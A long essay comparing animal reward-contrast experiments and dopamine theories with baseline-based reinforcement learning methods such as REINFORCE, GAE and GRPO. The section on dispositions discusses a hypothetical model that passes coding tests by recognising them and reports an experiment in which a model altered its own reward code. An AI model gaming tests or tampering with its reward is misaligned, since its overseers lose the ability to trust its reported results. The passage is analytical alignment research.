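Jaskir and Frank, in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, developed a brain model that comes closer to a policy. It has a critic and two actors, one that promotes actions and one that suppresses them. When an action turns out better than the critic expected, its weight rises in the first actor and falls in the second. A disappointing result has the opposite effect. The model also estimates how rewarding its surroundings are and uses that estimate to set the level of dopamine at the moment of choice. When rewards are plentiful, dopamine is higher and the actor that promotes actions has more influence. A fall in reward could thus change the model's behaviour by altering its stored weights, or by lowering dopamine while the weights stay the same. An experimenter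 who saw only that an animal had slowed down could not tell which had happened.

### Capaldi's theory of habits

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a rat's expectation would fall to that of the controls after a cut in reward and stay there. To explain why the rat runs more slowly than the controls, a theory has to connect prediction error to running itself. E. J. Capaldi's 1974 reinforcement-level theory did this by proposing that a habit gains strength when a reward exceeds what the animal expects and loses strength when the reward falls short. A single pellet would then strengthen running in a rat that expected nothing and weaken it in a rat that expected twelve. Of the animal theories, Capaldi's is the closest to training with a baseline.

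Several of the theory's predictions agree with the evidence. A cut in reward should weaken running, and a larger cut should weaken it more, as DiLollo and Beez found. A rise should strengthen running by more than an unchanged large reward does, and experimenters found this positive contrast once they gave their rats room to speed up. The theory can also explain why Capaldi and Lynch found contrast after a first cut but not after a second. Rats that have had both large and small rewards may expect something in between, so the second cut disappoints them less. In the theory, how far a habit falls and whether it recovers depend on how quickly the expectation adjusts.

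Experiments with sugar solutions fit less well. An averaged expectation cannot explain why Flaherty's rats reacted as strongly to the ninth drop in concentration as to the first. Capaldi's theory also implies that a solution poor enough to make rats drink less will weaken their habit of running to it, but rats ran to the weakened solution no more slowly than controls did.

Bower's two alleys are another difficulty, because a rat that can predict the single pellet gets what it expects and should not slow down. Capaldi's theory can account for the slow running if the rat has a single expectation for both alleys, somewhere between one pellet and eight. But the eight pellets in the other alley would then always exceed that expectation, so the rat should run faster there than rats that always get eight, and Bower's rats did not. They may already have been running as fast as they could, so the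 theory could still be right, but only if the ceiling argument holds.

### Failures of the rule and disputes over blocking

Animals also learn in some situations where the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no learning. If an experimenter plays a tone many times with no consequence, the animal later takes longer to learn that the tone predicts food. The animal had no reason to expect anything after the tone, so the error was zero and the tone's strength should not have changed. Animals can also revise their response to a cue that is absent. After a light and a tone have together predicted food, further pairing of the light alone with food can reduce the response to the tone. The rule cannot produce this result because it changes only cues that are present.

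Defenders reply that animals keep track of how sure they are. In the model in *Learning to predict*, each exposure to a tone makes the animal more confident of what the tone means, so it learns more slowly from later trials. The animal also knows that the light and the tone together account for the food, so if the light turns out to predict more of it, the tone must predict less. The model still subtracts expectation from reward, but the learning step varies in size and can be negative for an absent cue. This deals with both failures, though the model is much more complicated than the original rule.

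Pearce and Hall (1980) offered a different explanation of blocking. Kamin, and Rescorla and Wagner after him, supposed that an expected reward no longer produces learning. In Pearce and Hall's theory, the cue loses effectiveness instead, because animals pay less attention to cues whose consequences are no longer uncertain. Surprise still affects learning, but by controlling how much attention the animal pays to the cue. Blocking therefore doesn't prove that animals add up their expectations and subtract the total from the reward.

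Researchers have disagreed about how reliable blocking is. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016), in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, reported 15 experiments with rats and mice that failed to produce it, although their procedures were very similar or identical to published ones. They suggested that journals' preference for positive results might have made the effect look more reliable than it is.

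Soto (2017) replied that newer theories of learning would lead us to expect most of these failures. In ten of the experiments, the old and new cues were both sounds. An animal may treat two similar sounds as partly the same, so what it learned about the old one carries over to the new one and hides the blocking. In three others, the control animals hardly responded to the new cue, which left little response for blocking to reduce. Maes and colleagues answered that animals do not generalise between sounds enough to explain the results. Seraganian added that Maes and colleagues had averaged up to ten test trials, whereas Kamin had used one. Animals get no shock or food during these tests, so their responses fade and any difference between groups shrinks.

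Soto's objections cover 13 of the 15 experiments, which considerably weakens the case against blocking. But experimenters had previously obtained blocking with versions of the same procedures, and Soto's explanation came after the failures. Blocking also appears in insects. In *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* (2015), crickets that had already learned that a visual pattern predicted a reward did not reliably come to prefer an odour later presented with that pattern, while crickets without the earlier training did. Blocking is probably real but depends more on the choice of cues and tests than textbooks used to suggest.

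Even if blocking is rare, animals could still learn from reward minus expectation. Blocking requires them to pool the expectations from all the cues present, but an animal could instead keep a separate expectation for each cue and correct each by its own error. The replication dispute is therefore mainly about how animals pool their expectations. This matters for Bower's alleys because Capaldi's theory has to assume some pooling to explain the slow running there.

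### Other readings of dopamine

Recent experiments raise a more basic question about whether dopamine carries a prediction error at all. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn this, while those with 600 seconds between trials needed about nine. The second group received a tenth as many rewards per hour but learned in about the same total time. Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this, because they treat each pairing as a chance to learn and do not make the learning step proportional to the time since the last reward.

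To test whether fewer rewards a day made each one more exciting, the researchers gave another group six trials a day, 60 seconds apart. These mice learned as slowly per trial as the other mice with 60-second gaps. The relationship did have a limit, because mice with trials an hour apart needed 3.6 trials, more than the 1.3 predicted from shorter intervals.

Burke and colleagues explain the result with a model called ANCCR, in which the animal looks back after each reward and updates its record of how often the cue came before rewards. It then combines this record with the overall frequency of cues and rewards to work out how often a reward follows the cue. Because the animal updates the record only when it gets a reward, it has to learn more from each reward when rewards are rare. ANCCR fitted the mice's licking much better than a standard temporal-difference model. A temporal-difference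 model with a learning rate that grew with the interval between rewards came close to ANCCR, but it still needed more total time to learn at long intervals. It also did not reproduce the dopamine response to the tone after learning.

That near match matters for the shared-rule view because it leaves the spacing result as strong evidence against a fixed learning step, but much weaker evidence against the subtraction of expectation from reward. Supporters of prediction error have also produced evidence against ANCCR, though the dispute remains unsettled. Qian and colleagues gave animals extra rewards that made a cue less informative, and found that the cue lost more of its effect when the extra rewards came without warning than when another cue announced them. They argued that animals must be predicting forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that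 animals may treat the two cues as alike, so an announced reward still helps to maintain the link between cues in general and rewards.

Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also give time a central role in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*. In their account, an animal's response to a cue depends on how much the cue reduces the animal's uncertainty about when the reward will come, and dopamine release reflects that reduction. A tone that always comes two seconds before food is very informative if food is rare, but much less so if food comes every few seconds.

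An experiment with rats challenges the idea that dopamine acts as a score. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), researchers used light to set off bursts in dopamine cells while rats learned which events followed which. The rats learned to connect a cue with the event that came next, whether or not that event was a reward. If the bursts worked like positive prediction errors, they should instead have made the preceding cue valuable in itself. Learning such connections could also explain why stimulation overcame blocking in Steinberg's experiment, since a rat that has connected a new cue with sugar has a reason to approach the sugar when the cue appears. An advantage in machine training could not teach such a connection by itself, because it is a single number with no information about what the reward was.

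## The case for one learning rule: from reinforcement comparison to advantage estimates

Crediting an action by how far its reward exceeds a baseline goes back to the early 1980s, when a few computer scientists were reading animal psychology for ideas about learning. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton, at the University of Massachusetts, were examining the physiologist Harry Klopf's proposal that single neurons work to increase a local equivalent of pleasure. *Reinforcement Learning: Connections, Surprises, Challenges* (Barto, 2019) connects this proposal with the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated in 1911. The law holds that satisfaction strengthens the link between a situation and the preceding response, that discomfort weakens it, and that greater satisfaction strengthens it more. Thorndike did not mention expectation, so the law leaves open whether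 one pellet satisfies a rat that is used to twelve, a question that engineers who wanted machines to learn from rewards soon had to settle.

### Why a score needs a standard

In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (1998) ask of a reward of 5, "is that large or small?" A learner cannot tell from the number alone. Suppose a learner with 100 possible actions tries number 32 and scores 7.2. It needs something to compare that score with before it can use it, whereas it could act at once if a teacher told it that number 67 was the right choice.

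Sutton and Barto test whether learning from success and failure requires a comparison, using a learner with two actions that each either succeed or fail. When an action succeeds, the learner counts it as correct. When it fails, the learner counts the other action as correct. It then chooses the action with the higher count. This works well if the better action succeeds more than half the time and the worse one less than half.

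This learner does badly when the two actions succeed 10% and 20% of the time. The better action still fails on four attempts out of five, and each failure adds to the count of the worse action, so the learner goes back and forth. It also does badly when the success rates are 80% and 90%, because whichever action it tries first will probably succeed, and it can get stuck with that action. Over 2,000 simulated runs of each task, the learner chose the better action only slightly more than half the time.

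Sutton and Barto also ran two older methods that adjust the probabilities of the actions gradually. One was based on the same inferences from success and failure as the counting learner, and did little or no better. The other learned only from successes. It eventually did very well on the task with low success rates, but not on the one with high rates, and it was slow on both.

The counting learner uses a fixed standard, with every success above it and every failure below. When nearly every attempt fails, a failure carries little information. Suppose the learner instead tries both actions equally often, scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and subtracts its average score from each result. In the task with success rates of 10% and 20%, the average is 0.15. The better action scores 0.85 above average on a fifth of its attempts and 0.15 below on the rest, averaging +0.05 per attempt. The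 worse action averages −0.05. With rates of 80% and 90%, the average score rises to 0.85, but the two actions still average +0.05 and −0.05. A standard that moves with the average therefore gives the better action the same lead whether successes are rare or common.

Animals, like machines, have to tell better options from worse ones in both good and bad seasons, and this is the best reason to expect them to have arrived at similar rules. But it is only a reason to expect some standard of comparison, because an animal could remember how much reward each option has given and choose the best without subtracting an average.

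### The reinforcement-comparison algorithm

Sutton and Barto's solution, reinforcement comparison, keeps a preference for each action and a single reference reward for the whole task. The learner goes through three steps on every attempt.

1. It chooses an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the preferences: **probability of an action = e^(its preference) ÷ sum of e^(preference) over all actions**. Here e is about 2.718. This formula, called softmax, gives every action some chance and favours those with higher preferences.
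2. It updates the preference of the chosen action: **new preference = old preference + β × (reward − reference reward)**.
3. It updates the reference reward: **new reference = old reference + α × (reward − old reference)**.

The step sizes α and β are small positive numbers. In an example where both are 0.1, two actions start with preferences of 0, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The learner tries one action and receives a reward of 5. If the reference was 2, the action's preference rises to 0.3, its probability rises to about 57%, and the reference rises to 2.3. If the reference was 8, the preference falls to −0.3, the probability to about 43%, and the reference to 7.7.

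The reference reward is thus a running average that gives recent rewards more weight. With α at 0.1, if rewards shift to a new steady level, the average moves halfway there in about seven attempts. Sutton and Barto keep α constant because rewards change as the learner improves, even if the task stays the same. Improvement raises the reference reward, so an action that earned credit early in training can lose credit later for the same reward.

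The starting value of the reference can also have lasting effects. Suppose ten actions all give a reward of 10 and the reference starts at 0. The first action the learner tries gains a preference of 1, which raises its probability from 10% to about 23%. The learner is then more likely to pick that action again and raise its preference further, so it can favor that action for a long time, even though the others are just as good. A common remedy is to make the update smaller for actions that are already likely.

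Starting the reference too high has the opposite effect. Every reward falls below it, so each action becomes less likely once tried, and the learner moves on to the others. Engineers sometimes set a high starting value to make a learner try more actions. The pet dogs similarly moved between food boards more often when their food got worse, though not necessarily for the same reason.

### From one average to a critic

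Barto, Sutton and Brouwer were perhaps the first to use reinforcement comparison, in 1981. Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), developed the method at length and first presented the argument from the two hard tasks. Its title refers to a further problem, which arises when a reward comes long after the actions that led to it. A single average reward then doesn't help a learner work out which of, say, fifty moves was the good one.

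In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson trained a system to balance a pole, with a penalty when the pole fell. An actor chose the movements, and a critic learned to predict the penalty from the current situation. If the critic's prediction worsened after a movement, the actor became less likely to repeat that movement in that situation, even if the pole was still up. The system compared each new prediction, plus any reward or penalty, with the previous prediction. This standard for comparison could change at once when the pole tilted, because the critic made different predictions for different situations, but the prediction for each situation changed only gradually, with experience.

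With a critic, credit spreads backwards through a sequence of actions, much as the dopamine response moves from the juice to the light. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, gives the example of a monkey that has to reach for food, pick it up and bring it to its mouth. Its first success strengthens only the last movement. Once the critic has learned to predict food just before the monkey tastes it, another success also strengthens the movement before the last one. Learning stops when the critic predicts every step correctly and the actor always makes the right movements.

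Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, brought many of these methods under one formula, which he named REINFORCE:

**change in weight = step size × (reward − baseline) × eligibility**

A weight is one of a network's adjustable numbers. Its eligibility measures how much a small increase in the weight would have raised the probability of what the network did, as a fraction of that probability. If a unit switches on with probability 0.9, the eligibility of a weight on an active input is 0.1 when the unit switches on and −0.9 when it stays off. Rewarding an action the network nearly always takes therefore makes it only slightly more likely, because its probability is already close to 1.

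Reinforcement comparison fits Williams's formula if the learner computes its average before it sees the current reward. The older method that ignored failures also fits, with a baseline of zero. Its trouble with success rates of 80% and 90% shows what can happen to a learner without a baseline. Most attempts succeed, and each success strengthens whichever action the learner took, so early luck can determine which action it ends up preferring.

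The baseline in Williams's formula can also depend on the situation, so each of Bower's two alleys would have its own expectation. Williams's analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, and he reported only a general belief that reinforcement comparison worked better. His analysis also assumed that the relation between actions and rewards stays the same throughout training, whereas in a contrast experiment the experimenter changes it.

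### Standards for long answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) describe this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the situation is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the whole reward arrives with the last token. Training has to distribute credit for that single reward over what may be thousands of actions.

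One option is to train a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far and use its prediction as the baseline. Many people would call that network a critic. The second edition of Sutton and Barto's book, quoted in the teaching slides *Being Actor-Critic*, reserves the word for learned predictions that the learner also uses to update earlier predictions, which is called bootstrapping. With bootstrapping, a critic's mistakes can bias what the policy learns, a risk that a prediction used only as a baseline does not carry.

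Generalized advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues published in the mid-2010s, combines the two uses. The advantage of a step is its own temporal-difference error plus a shrinking share of the errors that follow:

**advantage = error now + (γλ) × next error + (γλ)² × the error after that + …**

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.) Suppose a model solves a maths problem in three steps. The second network puts its chance of success at 0.5 before it starts, 0.8 after a good first step and 0.2 after a mistake in the second. The final answer is wrong and earns 0. With γ at 1, the advantages are:

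| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good first step | +0.3 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Mistaken second step | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Final answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With λ at 0, training strengthens the good first step even though the answer failed, but only because the prediction of 0.8 was accurate. With λ at 1, it weakens the first step along with the rest, but relies less on the network's predictions. Training compares each step with a stored prediction, which changes only as fast as the network learns. If the policy improves quickly, the predictions lag behind, and training strengthens ordinary steps until the predictions catch up.

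Han and Hu point out that such predictions are hard to learn for unfinished text. Methods based on groups of answers avoid them. In GRPO and its relatives, the standard is the average score of several answers to the same prompt, so it changes as fast as the policy that writes them. That policy may be slightly out of date, because large training systems often generate text while updating the model. Every token in an answer gets the same score. In the maths example, if the other answers were right, training would penalize the good first step as much as the mistake. Over many groups, good first steps should still become more likely, because they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

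The group average derives from Sutton and Barto's reference reward, but it no longer carries the learner's reward history from one attempt to the next. If the advantage's origin in that reference reward supports comparisons with rats, the support is strongest for the oldest form of the method, which is not the one used to train most reasoning models.

### Which part of the machine matches which theory

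The critic's rule and the actor's rule are almost the same, as Barto notes. Leaving aside some detail, they are:

**critic: change in weight = step size × prediction error × strength of the cue**

**actor: change in weight = step size × prediction error × strength of the cue, for the chosen action only**

The critic's rule extends the Rescorla-Wagner rule to work from moment to moment. The reference reward also follows the Rescorla-Wagner rule, as it applies to an animal with a single cue that is always present, such as the experimental box. Preferences in reinforcement comparison follow the actor's rule and correspond to an animal's tendency to respond. The nearest psychological theory is Capaldi's account of how habits gain and lose strength.

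Blocking and the dopamine recordings mainly support a match with the critic, which GRPO does not have. A language model trained with GRPO has only a part that matches the actor, so the useful animal evidence is about how rewards change responses. That evidence gives weaker support for a shared rule.

Some of that evidence comes from inside the brain. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues monitored groups of neurons in mice and triggered dopamine cells whenever the neurons produced a chosen pattern of activity. The pattern became more frequent, and Barto (2019) takes this as some support for Klopf's idea that the law of effect applies to neurons. A signal that follows a pattern of brain activity can evidently strengthen that pattern, much as policy-gradient training strengthens what a network has just done. But the researchers triggered the dopamine bursts artificially, in place of a better-than-expected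 result, so the experiment did not test whether the brain produces such bursts by comparing reward with expectation.

Barto also warned against treating the actor as the whole animal. He thought an animal probably contains many systems of this kind, only some of which control its movements directly, and that the critic is inside the animal too. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumed that the animal's motivation stays the same. That assumption may be especially unsafe for a rat whose reward has just shrunk.

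The two sets of equations are similar partly because, according to Barto, the core ideas of reinforcement learning came from theories of animal conditioning. This makes the similarity weaker evidence than it looks, since finding a borrowed idea in the equations does not confirm it. The dopamine recordings are stronger evidence, because nobody designed the temporal-difference error to fit them.

### Why mastered behaviour stops earning credit

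A policy trained against a baseline gets less credit for each success as successes become more common. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, a right answer is 0.9 above average. If it gets the question right 90% of the time, a right answer is only 0.1 above average, and a wrong one is 0.9 below. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not the pattern. In a group of ten with nine right answers, each right answer has an advantage of about +0.33 and the wrong one has −3.

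When every answer in a group is right, the scores don't change the model, so it learns less and less from correct answers as its success rate rises. With groups of eight, all the answers are right less than 1% of the time for a question the model gets right half the time, about 43% of the time at a success rate of 90%, and about 92% of the time at 99%.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a cue's strength likewise stops rising once it reaches its limit, or asymptote. The parallel extends to blocking. Suppose a model already answers a question correctly every time and starts adding a compliment to some of its answers. If the scoring program checks only whether the answer is right, every answer still scores 1, with or without the compliment, so training does not strengthen the compliment. If the model had picked up the compliment earlier, when only some of its answers were right, and the compliment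 had appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones, training would have strengthened it.

A group in which every answer is wrong also produces no update. So if a fault in the scoring program marked every answer wrong, the model would not change, even if it had answered every question correctly the day before. An animal used to finding food would react quite differently to finding none, as it would to an overnight cut in reward.

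Learning that levels off is not good evidence of a baseline, however. In Williams's formula, the eligibility of an action also shrinks as the action becomes more likely. A unit that switches on 99% of the time has an eligibility of only 0.01 when it does, so its weights would hardly change after a reward of 1 even with a baseline of zero. Subtracting an expected reward of 0.99 makes the change another hundred times smaller. Animal learning is similarly ambiguous, because animals would also stop improving if habits simply had a maximum strength. Blocking and overexpectation are better tests, since they depend on what the animal expects.

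A trained policy keeps a behaviour after that behaviour stops receiving credit, as a rat keeps a habit of the kind Dayan describes. But training on other questions changes the same network, and may damage a skill that no longer produces updates of its own. Once some answers in a group begin to fail, the scores in that group differ again, and training pushes the policy to restore the skill.

### From reinforced computations to dispositions

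Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, use this account of training to predict what kind of agent it produces. They note that an ordinary policy never receives its reward as an input. The training program turns the reward into an advantage, which sets the direction and size of a change to the weights that produced the action. Training therefore strengthens whatever computation came before a better-than-expected result. The trained policy tends to repeat those computations in similar situations, and it need not desire reward.

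Suppose a program rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. Training may strengthen a habit of reading error messages carefully or checking unusual inputs. If the model sometimes writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results, training will strengthen that too. In this account, a model that cheats this way has learned a trick for passing tests, but not necessarily to pursue the reward itself. It might not act on a chance to raise its reward without writing any code.

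With a baseline, the credit a computation gets depends on how well the policy was already doing, a point the argument usually leaves out. If two methods solve a problem equally well and earn equal rewards, the one the model finds first gets most of the credit. By the time the second appears, the policy usually succeeds already, so the second method earns little. The policy may therefore keep an early shortcut only because it came first. A later method that earned more reward would still beat the average and could replace the first.

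Critics object that training selects for high reward, and that a policy which pursued reward for its own sake would do well in every task. Defenders answer that the same selection favours everything that went along with reward during training, so if reward always came from finishing a task, training favoured finishing tasks just as strongly. They add that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their main aim in life. This answer shows that training need not produce a reward-seeker, but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is.

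Language models are a harder case, because their training data includes a great deal about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model may already produce thoughts about what a grader will reward, and training will strengthen those thoughts if they lead to better scores. An earlier version of the argument was that a learner would form other aims before it had a concept of reward. By 2025 some of its defenders had given that up for language models, though they still expected that ordinary training would not make pursuit of the reward signal a model's main aim. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, and the model altered its own reward code in well under 1% of runs. This is evidence against one extreme form of reward-seeking, but we can infer little from it about milder forms, because a model that pursues a high score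 usually behaves the same way as one that pursues the task itself.

The rule therefore predicts less about dispositions than it first appears to. We can predict from it that training strengthens what came before success, but not which of the many computations in a large network came before it, or how the strengthened ones will behave in new situations. Two policies with the same rewards and baseline could end up with different dispositions because they began with different habits.

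Humans are the other main evidence for this argument. People learn partly from rewards during their lives, and most come to care about friends, work and places more than about the brain signals that helped form those attachments. Some people become addicted to drugs that act on those signals, so this outcome is not guaranteed. Sceptics reply that human concern for others depends on a long evolutionary history that no machine shares. Defenders answer that a mechanism can work without the history that produced it, as aeroplanes fly without having evolved. That is a fair point, but aircraft designers understood lift, and nobody has a comparable account of how human values form. People's attachments may also depend on learning which events follow one another, which a single advantage score cannot teach.

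## The case that contrast is motivation and not learning

Psychologists who explain contrast by motivation think that when a rat's food is cut, the rat keeps its habit of running but is less motivated to run. They agree that the rat learns what to expect at the end of the runway, but they deny that a disappointing meal weakens the link between the alley and running. If they are right, the rat's slower running is poor evidence about what a policy-gradient update does to a policy.

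Clark Hull first held the opposite position and later came to this one. His 1943 theory, in which habits grew a little with each rewarded trial, could not explain how quickly Crespi's rats changed speed, and work on latent learning raised the same difficulty. In 1930 Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. They added food on the eleventh day, and by the next day the rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. The rats had evidently already learned the route but had lacked a reason to follow it.

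By 1952 Hull had separated habit from reward size. Leaving out some smaller terms, his revised rule was

**strength of response = habit × drive × incentive**

Habit now depended on the number of rewarded trials, drive on hunger, and incentive on the size of the reward. Suppose a well-trained rat has a habit of 0.9 and a drive of 1, and that incentive is 0.8 for twelve pellets and 0.3 for one. Cutting the reward from twelve pellets to one lowers the strength of running, the product of the three, from 0.72 to 0.27 but leaves the habit at 0.9. If the experimenter restores the twelve pellets, the rat should soon run fast again, because it only has to relearn the size of the reward.

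An equally well-trained control rat that always got one pellet also has a strength of 0.27, so something other than strength must push the shifted rat's performance below the control's.

### Amsel's frustration theory

Abram Amsel, who had studied under Kenneth Spence, proposed in 1958 that the extra push is frustration. In his theory, a rat that finds food at the end of an alley often enough comes to expect it there. If the food is then missing or much reduced, the surprise puts the rat into an unpleasant emotional state, which Amsel called primary frustration, according to a summary by Riemer and colleagues. A rat that had never expected food would not feel this frustration.

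On later trials the sight of the alley reminds the rat of the frustration as well as of the food. Amsel called this anticipatory frustration. It makes the rat want to stop, turn back or do something else, and these tendencies compete with running. The control rat has no such conflict, so it runs faster for the same single pellet. The conflict takes a few trials to develop, which fits the delay before Crespi's rats reached their slowest speed. The conflict fades once the rat expects only one pellet and is no longer disappointed.

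Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel tested for primary frustration in 1952 with two runways placed end to end. Rats found food in a box at the end of the first runway, then ran down the second to another box with food. Once the rats were used to this, the experimenters left the first box empty on half of the trials. The rats ran down the second runway faster after an empty box than after a full one. Eating might have slowed the rats down, so in 1959 Allan Wagner added a group that never found food in the first box. Those rats ran more slowly than rats that had expected food and found none.

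Frustration therefore speeds a rat up just after a disappointment and slows it down when it expects one. Each effect makes sense separately, but together they let the theory explain either an increase or a decrease in activity. The theory makes a firm prediction only when the experimenter specifies in advance where the rat will be when it is frustrated and what else it could do there.

### Why occasional rewards make animals persist

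Suppose one group of rats finds food on every run and another finds it on a random half of its runs. The experimenter then stops giving food to either group. The rats that had food every time usually give up sooner. This is the partial reinforcement extinction effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s. It is hard to explain with any theory in which rewards build habits and failures weaken them, because the half-rewarded rats should have the weaker habit.

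In Amsel's theory, a rat that finds food on half its runs soon learns to expect food and is frustrated when there is none. It begins to anticipate frustration in the alley but goes on running, and because half of those runs end in food, anticipated frustration becomes one of its cues for running. When the food stops altogether, the rat is frustrated again, but it has already learned to respond to that feeling by running. A rat that always found food has the feeling for the first time, and it disrupts the rat's running.

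A simpler explanation, that half-rewarded rats take longer to notice that the food has stopped, cannot fully account for their persistence. They do get less evidence of the change, since after twenty empty runs a half-rewarded rat has missed only ten expected meals, while a rat that always found food has missed twenty. But in experiments in the early 1960s, rats that had partial reward and then a long block of reward on every trial still persisted longer than rats without the partial stage, even though the end of food should have been equally obvious to both groups.

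Amsel's frustration theory has its own difficulties explaining persistence. In the 1960s Capaldi, whose later theory of habits resembles training with a baseline, pointed out that rats become persistent mainly when an empty run comes just before a rewarded one. They persist much less if the same number of empty runs come at the end of each day, with no reward soon after. Capaldi inferred that the rat remembers the last outcome, and that the memory of an empty box becomes a cue for running when the next run is rewarded. Persistence can also develop after only a handful of training trials, which leaves little time for an expectation to form and be frustrated. Nor does frustration theory readily explain the reverse effect, which some experimenters have found when the same animal learns one signal for certain reward and another for occasional reward. In those experiments, the animal keeps responding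 longer to the certain signal.

### Drugs and stress hormones

If frustration causes contrast, a drug that relieves anxiety should reduce contrast. Charles Flaherty's laboratory tested this with chlordiazepoxide, a tranquilliser sold as Librium, in rats shifted from 32% sugar solution to 4%. The drugged rats drank more of the weak solution than shifted rats without the drug. Chlordiazepoxide can also increase appetite, so the experimenters gave it to unshifted rats too, and it changed their drinking much less. Alcohol and barbiturates also reduce negative contrast. Anti-anxiety drugs do not reduce positive contrast, as we would expect if a better meal causes no frustration. But positive contrast is hard to produce, which makes a drug's effect on it hard to measure.

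After a cut in reward, a tranquilliser given just before a session can bring a rat's drinking closer to the control level before the rat has had much time to relearn. If the cut had erased part of a habit, the drug would have no obvious way to restore it.

The timing of the drug's effect fits the theory less well. Chlordiazepoxide usually has no effect on contrast on the first day of the weak solution but reduces it on the second. Similarly, Flaherty, Becker and Pohorecky reported in 1985 that shifted rats had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood than controls on the second day but not on the first. Flaherty concluded that a rat first searches for the missing sugar and becomes distressed only when the search fails. But the rats already drink less than controls on the first day, so contrast begins before there is evidence of stress. Midazolam, a related and faster-acting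 drug, has reduced contrast on the first day too, so the two stages may be less distinct than the chlordiazepoxide results suggest.

Chlordiazepoxide also has little effect on simultaneous contrast. A rat that regularly receives two rewards responds less to the poorer one with or without the drug. Distress therefore seems to be part of the reaction to a loss, but it seems a poor explanation for why Bower's rats ran slowly, since they knew what each alley held.

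### Shock and the loss of reward

Frustration theory treats the loss of food as similar to a painful event, so experience with one should affect how an animal copes with the other. Brown and Wagner tested this in 1964. One group of rats ran for food that was sometimes missing. A second group always found food but was also shocked on half of its runs, weakly at first and then more strongly. A third group always found food and was never shocked. The experimenters later stopped the food for some rats in each group and gave the others a shock with their food. Compared with the third group, rats used to missing food kept running longer when they were shocked, and rats used to shocks kept running longer when the food stopped.

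Rosellini and Seligman found in 1975 that the harm done by inescapable shocks can carry over to a different task. They trained rats to run for food and then, in different equipment, gave some of them inescapable shocks. Later they left the food box empty and let the rats jump over a hurdle to get away from it. Rats that had not had inescapable shocks learned to leave the box, but most of those that had did not. Rats would apparently work to escape the empty box, which is hard to explain if the missing food only weakened their habit of running.

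Transfer in both directions between shock and lost reward suggests that the two produce a common state. This evidence is not conclusive, because a rat that has learned to keep going through one of them may have learned something more general, such as that effort is eventually rewarded.

### Longer lever presses

Slower running can mean frustration, caution or lack of interest. In *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure*, Mármol Contreras, Vasquez and colleagues (2023) looked for a more direct sign in how long a rat holds down a lever. Sixteen male rats had to press twelve times for each reward, which was four sugar pellets for half of them and one for the rest. When the experimenters cut the larger reward to one pellet, the rats that had been earning four held the lever down longer than before, while those that had always earned one did not.

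The researchers wanted to rule out tiredness, since rats also press for longer when each reward takes more presses. In this experiment, both groups did the same amount of work per reward. The researchers also removed the step-by-step lights for some of the rats, to test whether any change in routine would lengthen the presses, and found no effect. In a separate experiment, rats went through hours in which pressing earned nothing. When food returned, their presses became shorter again, even though they had been working for longer.

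The evidence for contrast in this experiment is weaker than the evidence that presses lengthen when rewards stop. Each rat's score was its press length after the cut divided by its own earlier average, so the groups differed in how much their presses changed. If rats press for longer when the reward is small, the downshifted rats would change more but end up level with the controls. The groups had not differed detectably before the cut, which counts against this explanation, but with only eight rats per group, a difference could easily have gone undetected. The result also came from a second attempt, so the rats had already been through one cut. In the first attempt, which required twenty presses per reward, both groups averaged fewer than five rewards a session, so the experimenters restored the original rewards, lowered the requirement and tried again after four sessions.

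After the successful cut, the downshifted rats earned about as many rewards as the controls, so counting rewards would have shown no contrast. If long presses do reflect frustration, a rat can be frustrated without working less.

### Animals already in a bad state

A motivational theory also predicts that an animal's general condition affects its reaction to loss. Phelps, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Psychopharmacological characterisation of the successive negative contrast effect in rats*, describe the hypothesis that animals in worse emotional states react more strongly or for longer. They started from this hypothesis when they tested drugs on rats that poked their noses into a hole for four pellets.

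Two experiments modestly support the view that contrast is motivation and not learning. In *Long-term changes in cognitive bias and coping response*, rats exposed to unpredictable stress in adolescence reacted more strongly to a later cut in sugar than unstressed rats, though the two groups had licked at similar rates before the cut. The difference in reaction was barely statistically significant, and the groups' licking did not differ during recovery. In *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions in mice*, experimenters picked up some mice by the tail, which mice dislike, and let others walk into a tunnel. Both groups licked in shorter bursts than their controls just after a cut in sugar, but only the tail-handled mice still did in the next block of sessions. Daniel's doubts about averaging sessions in blocks also apply to this result.

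Dopamine measurements do not show whether the animal's motivation or its habit has changed. *A System Computational Model of Implicit Emotional Learning* describes work by Genn and colleagues in which rats that had always drunk a 4% sugar solution released more dopamine in part of the striatum as they drank it. Rats switched from 32% to 4% showed no such increase, and they started fewer bouts of licking. A reward that falls short of expectation should produce this pattern whether dopamine adjusts habits, drives present effort or does both.

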